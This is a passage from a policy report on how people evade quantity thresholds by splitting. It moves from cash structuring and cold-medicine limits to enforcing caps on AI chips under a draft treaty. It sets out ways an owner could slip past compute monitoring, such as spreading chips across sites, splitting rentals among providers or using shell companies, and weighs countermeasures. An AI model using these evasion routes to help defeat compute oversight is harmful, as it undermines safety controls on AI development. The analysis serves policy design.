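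A report could lead to prison for a criminal, who therefore has a much larger C and will pay for many more sheds. Raising the cost of splitting therefore tends to change how honest people behave first. In the illegal market for cold medicine, producers bought boxes for at least four times the pharmacy price, which gives a rough idea of how much criminals will pay.

Slemrod's article also says that people respond to taxes most readily by changing the timing of a transaction, then by changing its accounting, and least readily by changing their real behaviour. When the top American income tax rate rose in 1993, Wall Street firms that had paid a third of their bonuses at the end of the year and two-thirds at the start of the next reversed the proportions. The evasions in the seven cases fit this pattern fairly well. People deposited the money on another day or bought the medicine in a friend's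 name, which is far easier than going without.

### Bunching as a detection signal

Bunching just below a threshold shows that people are reacting to it, so officials can use bunching to look for evasion. The Colombian study found 49,631 more purchases just below the threshold for small purchases than a smooth distribution would predict. This excess made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the threshold. The cluster moved with the threshold each January, and none remained at the previous year's position, which rules out a simple preference for round numbers. In Chile, there was no bunching at one threshold after the government abolished it in 2024.

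The bunched Colombian contracts were also worse value for money. Those just below the threshold for a full public tender attracted about 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7 for contracts just above it. The threshold applied only to a contract's starting value, and the law lets agencies enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it. Of the bunched contracts, 46% ended above the threshold they had avoided.

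Banks can apply the same method to money laundering. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) tested whether criminals had learned the confidential amounts at which a Danish bank's software raises an alert. It grouped transactions by size, fitted a smooth curve to the sizes far from the alert level, and compared the curve with the actual numbers near it. If criminals were splitting transactions to avoid alerts, there would be too many just below the level and too few above it. The study found no sign of this in about 300,000 transactions of two kinds.

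They also added splitting to simulated data to see how much was needed for the method to detect it. When they split 0.5% of transactions, every version of the test detected it. At 0.1%, two of three versions detected it in a set of 250,000 transactions, and none did in a set of 50,000. The study did not test the method's assumption that launderers stay close to the threshold. A launderer with $90,000 could make thirty deposits of $3,000 instead of ten of $9,000 and leave no cluster just below $10,000. That would take three times as many visits to the bank, so watching for bunching at least makes splitting more work.

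A cluster in the overall figures does not identify individual customers, so banks use simpler rules to do that. *JevRisk* (2026), a study that uses a language model to rate customers' risk, treats two or more cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000, just below Canada's reporting threshold, as a warning sign. It flagged 0.5% of customers. Some may be shopkeepers whose weekly takings happen to fall in that range.

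Officials need records from below a threshold to see bunching just under it. The American database of cash reports contains only transactions or daily totals above $10,000, so it cannot show a cluster at $9,500, though banks can see one in their own accounts.

The absence of bunching is weaker evidence than its presence. *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020) found that fewer than a quarter of British employees bunched at tax notches even where doing so would have given them more to spend and more free time. Most could not easily adjust their earnings. Criminals may also fail to bunch because they don't know the threshold. The size of a cluster is not a direct measure of how responsive people are, as Blomquist, Newey and colleagues argued about taxpayers in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (2017).

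### How far the comparison can be trusted

Seven cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Even if each of the six features in the table were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven. Only cash has a general offence of splitting, but it also has banks with computers, legal duties and a fear of fines, so comparing cash with guns cannot show how much the offence contributes. Five of the seven sets of rules are mainly American, and they may owe some of their weaknesses to American politics, which led to the ban on a gun register, for example.

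Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because they hold the product and the country fixed. The best examples are studies of states that restricted cold medicine at different times and of guns bought in Virginia before and after its purchase limit. But each measured only one change, and neither limit covered goods that a government already inspected.

The illegal activity is hard to measure. The highest estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 is more than ten times the lowest. Most figures for the other goods come from police and regulators, and they rise when officials look harder. A threshold's failures also leave better records than its successes. Investigators who bought radioactive material with a forged licence wrote a report about it, but a thief who gave up after seeing a second locked door would not appear in any statistics.

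The gravest attacks are so rare that there are hardly any to count. If a threshold cut the yearly chance of a chemical or radiological attack from 4% to 2%, which would be a great success, the chance of twenty years without an attack would rise only from 44% to 67%. A long quiet period would therefore be fairly likely with or without the rule.

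## Which features carry over to networked computing hardware

AI chips are easier to track out of the factory than most of the goods described so far, because few companies can make them and each chip is expensive and has a serial number. They are harder to count once in use, because chips in different places can work on the same job and owners can rent them to customers they never meet.

### From the factory to the first buyer

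Rules are easier to enforce when few companies supply a good, unless buyers can find other sources, as methamphetamine producers did within months in 1995. Chip buyers would have far fewer alternatives. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. It also concludes that a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

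Scher and colleagues would station monitors along this supply chain and halt production wherever tracking proved impossible. They acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that the period in which so few firms make advanced chips is ending, while some of the technical controls a treaty would need are still years from use.

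Serial numbers help only if someone keeps a list of them. Guns have serial numbers, but Congress has forbidden a central register of gun sales. Under the draft treaty, each government would register the type, number and location of the chips in every covered chip cluster, with serial numbers where available. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. The American Diffusion Rule of 2025 was weaker on this point, because a company could have regained part of its allowance by reporting chips as lost.

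AI chips are expensive, so their sales leave records. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Electricity use reveals only large sites. Sixteen H100s, at about 700 watts each, draw about 11 kilowatts, which is normal for a workshop or a restaurant. A hundred thousand draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and the transmission lines for that load are visible in satellite images.

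### What a small holding can do

Four kilograms of plutonium remain four kilograms however long the owner keeps them, but the computation that chips do accumulates. A cap on chips therefore protects only if nobody finds it worthwhile to run a permitted number of chips for longer.

Today few developers would wait. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest training run worth starting. If a run takes too long, a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. The limit in years is

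T = 1 / (h + s + m)

where h, s and m are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. Rahman puts current growth at 1.37 times, 3 times and 3.5 times a year, so the rates add up to about 2.67 and the limit is four and a half months. Under a treaty like the draft, Rahman assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3%. The limit then rises to 740 days.

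Sixteen H100s would need about 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty bans training. Because the treaty would slow the whole field, it would become worthwhile to run a small cluster for almost exactly that long. Inspectors would have two years to find the cluster, but the slowness of sixteen chips would no longer be much of a deterrent.

With most goods, people also have to bring small amounts together before they can use them as one large amount. Somebody must collect the boxes of cold medicine from each buyer, and a thief must carry radioactive sources out of each locked room. Police can watch for those meetings and journeys. Chips can work together from separate sites by exchanging data. Rahman's modelling finds that training a large model across many small sites would be feasible, though more expensive than training it in one place.

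A cap on chip holdings does not apply to customers who rent, because they use chips without possessing them. But the owner of a rented chip knows how many hours each customer has used and can stop the service at any time, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped.

Tracking production under the treaty would not account for chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s to China. These untracked chips will lose importance faster than an old stock of guns, since an AI chip usually stays in service for only a few years. If inspectors tracked all new production, the number of useful untracked chips would shrink each year.

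### The clauses against splitting

The draft treaty has clauses against splitting up holdings, because an owner could otherwise escape the cap by moving a few machines to another building. These clauses resemble rules that governments already apply to other goods.

| What the draft forbids | Closest precedent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up, hiding or reassigning chips so that a covered cluster falls outside the definition | The ban on structuring cash deposits | An owner who bought in small lots from the start |
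| Moving small holdings among sites to defeat monitoring | The IAEA's inspections of several sites at nearly the same time | Moves between sites that nobody has on a list |
| Gathering or networking small holdings until they exceed the cap | The single-barrier rule for radioactive sources | Connections that an inspector cannot see |

The clause against breaking up clusters covers reassigning chips "to evade this requirement" or so that a cluster drops out of the definition. Suppose a university with 24 H100s sells eight to a nearby college to avoid moving its machines to a monitored site. The university does not want to train anything dangerous, but the draft, read strictly, forbids the sale because its purpose is to take the cluster out of the definition. American officials, by contrast, counted it a success when more than 3,000 facilities removed, reduced or changed their stocks of dangerous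 chemicals. A smaller chemical tank is less dangerous, but dividing a cluster may only make it harder to find, so the stricter rule is reasonable for chips.

These clauses bind governments, so each government would have to write its own criminal law for owners and decide what an owner must know before splitting holdings becomes an offence. US Supreme Court justices disagreed on that question when it arose over cash.

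A wider gap is that the draft adds up chips by place and by connection, but not by owner. A company could buy 160 H100s and keep 16 in each of ten towns. If the chips were never together and the sites do not work together, the company has neither broken up a cluster nor formed one. The cash rules are stricter, since a bank adds up deposits both by the person who carries the money and by the person who owns it. Counting chips by owner would be fairly easy, because inspectors could start from invoices. But it would also cover retailers, hospital groups and universities whose departments have nothing to do with each other, and a determined buyer could still use straw buyers.

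The draft also has a small error at its threshold. It defines a covered cluster as having more than sixteen H100-equivalents and lets small holdings of less than sixteen stay undeclared, so a holding of exactly sixteen fits neither description. Many owners would have exactly sixteen, because manufacturers sell H100s in servers of eight.

### Can anyone prove that chips are networked?

The shared buildings and fast cables in the draft's definition are easy to check, though an owner might connect a cable after the inspector has left. A group of sites with ordinary internet connections is harder to check, because it counts as one cluster only if its chips work together.

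Rahman doubts that a regulator who found one such site could always prove that it belonged to a larger operation. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an outside observer learns little from it. A prosecutor in a structuring case has to prove why a customer split his deposits, but the bank has recorded the amount, date and branch of each one. With a private computer, the suspect holds the records of what it did last month. An inspection may still turn up software or correspondence that reveals the other sites.

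A trustworthy meter on each chip would supply the missing records. The H100 already counts its operations and the data it exchanges with other chips, but engineers designed these counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak evidence when an owner wants to deceive. Ansari cites estimates that proper metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Ansari argues that the meter need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves a trace, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

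Legislators could make a chip limit easier to enforce by shifting the burden of proof to owners. FinCEN tells banks to presume that two companies with one owner are separate unless there is evidence that they operate as one. A chip law could presume the reverse, requiring an owner with several small sites to show that they do not work together. Firms with branch offices would then have to open their computers to inspectors, a heavy demand on those that hold a lawful quantity of chips.

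The draft also restricts research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. The rules on cold medicine, cash and guns did not suppress knowledge of how to get round them. Some of the research is already public and developers are continuing it, so the restriction could slow the development of new methods but not withdraw existing ones.

### Customer checks at cloud providers

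Most developers rent at least part of their computing power, so the companies that rent it out are in a similar position to banks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make these companies check their customers as banks do. A provider would verify the identity of any customer whose use passed a threshold, identify the customer's ultimate owners, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. It could measure use without reading customers' data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing and can convert them into FLOP.

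Since nobody knows in advance how much computing power a customer will use, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access. They expect few borderline cases, because almost all customers use either about as much computing power as a leading developer or far less.

They also expect customers to split their work. If a laboratory needs 1.2 times the threshold amount and rents 0.3 times the threshold from each of four providers, its use stays below even the first warning level at every provider. Only a total across all four, like the total for cold medicine in the pharmacies' log, would show that the laboratory had passed the threshold.

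*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea by proposing that providers keep records, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. Providers would also measure the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total computation used. This would expose a developer who did the first part of a training run with one provider and then moved to another, because the run would need unusually high speed at each provider even if neither total looked large.

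Pooling records raises an antitrust problem because cloud companies are competitors, and American law restricts what competitors may tell one another about their business. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to break antitrust law, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance, or a statute, for computing. They also suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies learn which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

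Such a method matches names, so it would miss a laboratory that rents through two shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule requiring companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them would reduce this risk. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule now does little to reduce the risk from domestic customers.

The privacy objection concerns how much a provider may see of what its customers do. Some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data, and customers pay for that assurance. Chip-hours and network patterns reveal less about a customer than the data would, but they are also weaker evidence of what the chips are being used for. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from such patterns with 95% accuracy, in tests where nobody was trying to disguise the work.

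Reporting raises harder privacy problems when customers are abroad. A duty to report European customers to Washington would probably face a legal challenge, because the European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Customers might also move to countries that require less reporting. Heim and colleagues would let providers report customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, and they suggest making access to the best chips depend on adopting common rules.

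Some providers are poorly suited to enforcing limits because they share their customers' interests. Google trains models on its own machines, while Microsoft and Amazon have large financial ties with OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues think such providers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and propose extra outside scrutiny of them. Banks had no such stake in most of their depositors, but they were still slow to follow the cash-reporting rules. Egan and Heim write that regulators hardly enforced these rules from 1972 to 1985, and that reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

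These schemes are for the largest customers. Egan and Heim would start at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost about $50 million by the estimate they use. Epoch AI puts that amount at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty starts monitoring at 10²² FLOP, about 2,100 times lower, or some $24,000 of computing at the same price per operation. At that level, providers would be checking university research groups and small companies, and the scheme would begin to resemble the cash reports, most of which nobody opens.

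### Remedies and their burdens

The table gives Rahman's ratings of six measures against training across undeclared sites. They are one researcher's judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | Effect on private evaders | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| A second threshold, on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
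| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman rejects capping internet speeds because governments would have to slow ordinary households' connections drastically. Rahman also rejects monitoring traffic because it would reveal very little.

A registry would record each chip's sale, transfer and disposal. It works well against splitting because spreading work over many sites takes more chips than doing it in one place, which leaves more gaps in the records. It would not cover chips sold before it began unless their owners came forward. Owners would have some paperwork, and the list would need protection from intruders, as the American register of dangerous chemicals did.

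Scher and colleagues decided against registering every loose chip, but they also expect that the cap may have to fall, which is a good reason to reconsider. If it dropped from sixteen chips to eight, everyone with nine to sixteen would have to declare them, and officials would not know who these people were. If reporting were required well below the possession cap, inspectors would already have their names.

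To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slower reply doesn't establish how far away the chip is, because the network may have caused the delay. With enough servers nearby, the method can show that a chip is in Germany rather than China. It is much less useful for showing that two chips in the same city work for the same person.

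*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. These checks are the best-known part of the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

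The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including company attestations, which would leave the counting to the owner. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that on-site audits, another option, need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the schedule could move chips before the auditors came. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason. A committee of the House of Representatives passed this version in March 2026, and senators were considering it for the annual defence bill that autumn. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills against chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense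 Bill* (2026).

**Rewards for whistleblowers.** Every additional site needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them may report it. Traffickers who use many straw buyers run the same risk. The US securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information produces. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports, and Rahman wants them for reports of illegal training runs too. Rewards cost law-abiding owners almost nothing and work for existing chips. They are much less effective against a government, which can imprison the informant.

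**Inspections.** Under New START, the United States and Russia each carried out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear sites. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across an operation's suspected sites, because the operation might keep running if it lost only a few of them. Under the draft treaty, such visits need approval from an executive council that decides by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China. Read alone, this provision would let either country block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections are much harder to block, but no state had requested one by late 2025.

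**Memory.** A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that train it, so a limit on memory hinders training across small sites. Rahman estimates that under MIRI's memory test, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a large violation would cost about 50% more. An ordinary eight-chip server has half the threshold amount of memory, and research workstations have less, so few additional owners would have to register.

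A cluster is covered if it exceeds either limit, so an owner could not avoid coverage by reducing only one of the two, as Nvidia did with the H800.

### How low a threshold inspectors can enforce

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: monitoring chips at declared sites, tracking new chips into those sites, and finding hidden chips. Because inspectors follow each chip individually, the first two remain workable as the threshold falls, although they cost more. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder because a small site looks like any other building.

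The study estimates that satellites can detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site of 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and a site of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one small test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre that used more than ten megawatts and missed all four that used less. According to the study, intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out.

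Governments could set the threshold at the level where violations become detectable. They did so in 1963, when the Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because other countries could not reliably detect them. But the right limit on cluster size depends on how much computation a training run may legally use. One of the other proposals in the study's comparison would ban clusters above roughly 10,000 H100s and allow runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which 10,000 of those chips would need about three years to reach. The draft treaty bans runs starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same chips would reach in little more than a day. A training limit that low also requires a cap on chips far below what satellites can detect.

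Those who think a cap of sixteen is enforceable propose methods other than satellite surveillance. Scher and colleagues would use sales records, mandatory declarations, interviews with the technicians who install machines, and offers to buy or house loose chips. Rahman concludes that registries, rewards, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together make large hidden operations detectable again.

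Simple probability supports them up to a point. Suppose that officials have a 1% chance each year of discovering any particular undeclared site. Someone with one site will probably never meet them. If discoveries are independent, someone with 100 sites faces a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

that officials find at least one of them within a year. Weak enforcement against each small holder can thus amount to fairly strong enforcement against anyone who pools many small holdings. But the discovery helps only if the officials can tell what they have found. Sixteen chips in a back room are lawful, and the case collapses unless somebody can connect them to the other ninety-nine rooms.

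On the opposing view, what matters is the largest stock that could stay hidden. The cap on small clusters would constrain only honest owners, because the regime would monitor only the chips that owners had chosen to disclose. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a violation, so the same hidden stock becomes more dangerous each year.

Which view is right depends mostly on who is hiding the chips. Within a country whose government wants the rule to work, a cap of sixteen is probably about as enforceable as the limits on cold medicine. Most owners would comply, small evasions would succeed, and large ones would need many accomplices. A government that evades the cap controls the sales records, customs officers and police that would otherwise make it enforceable. The study leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and Rahman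 rates none of the six measures higher than medium against a state.
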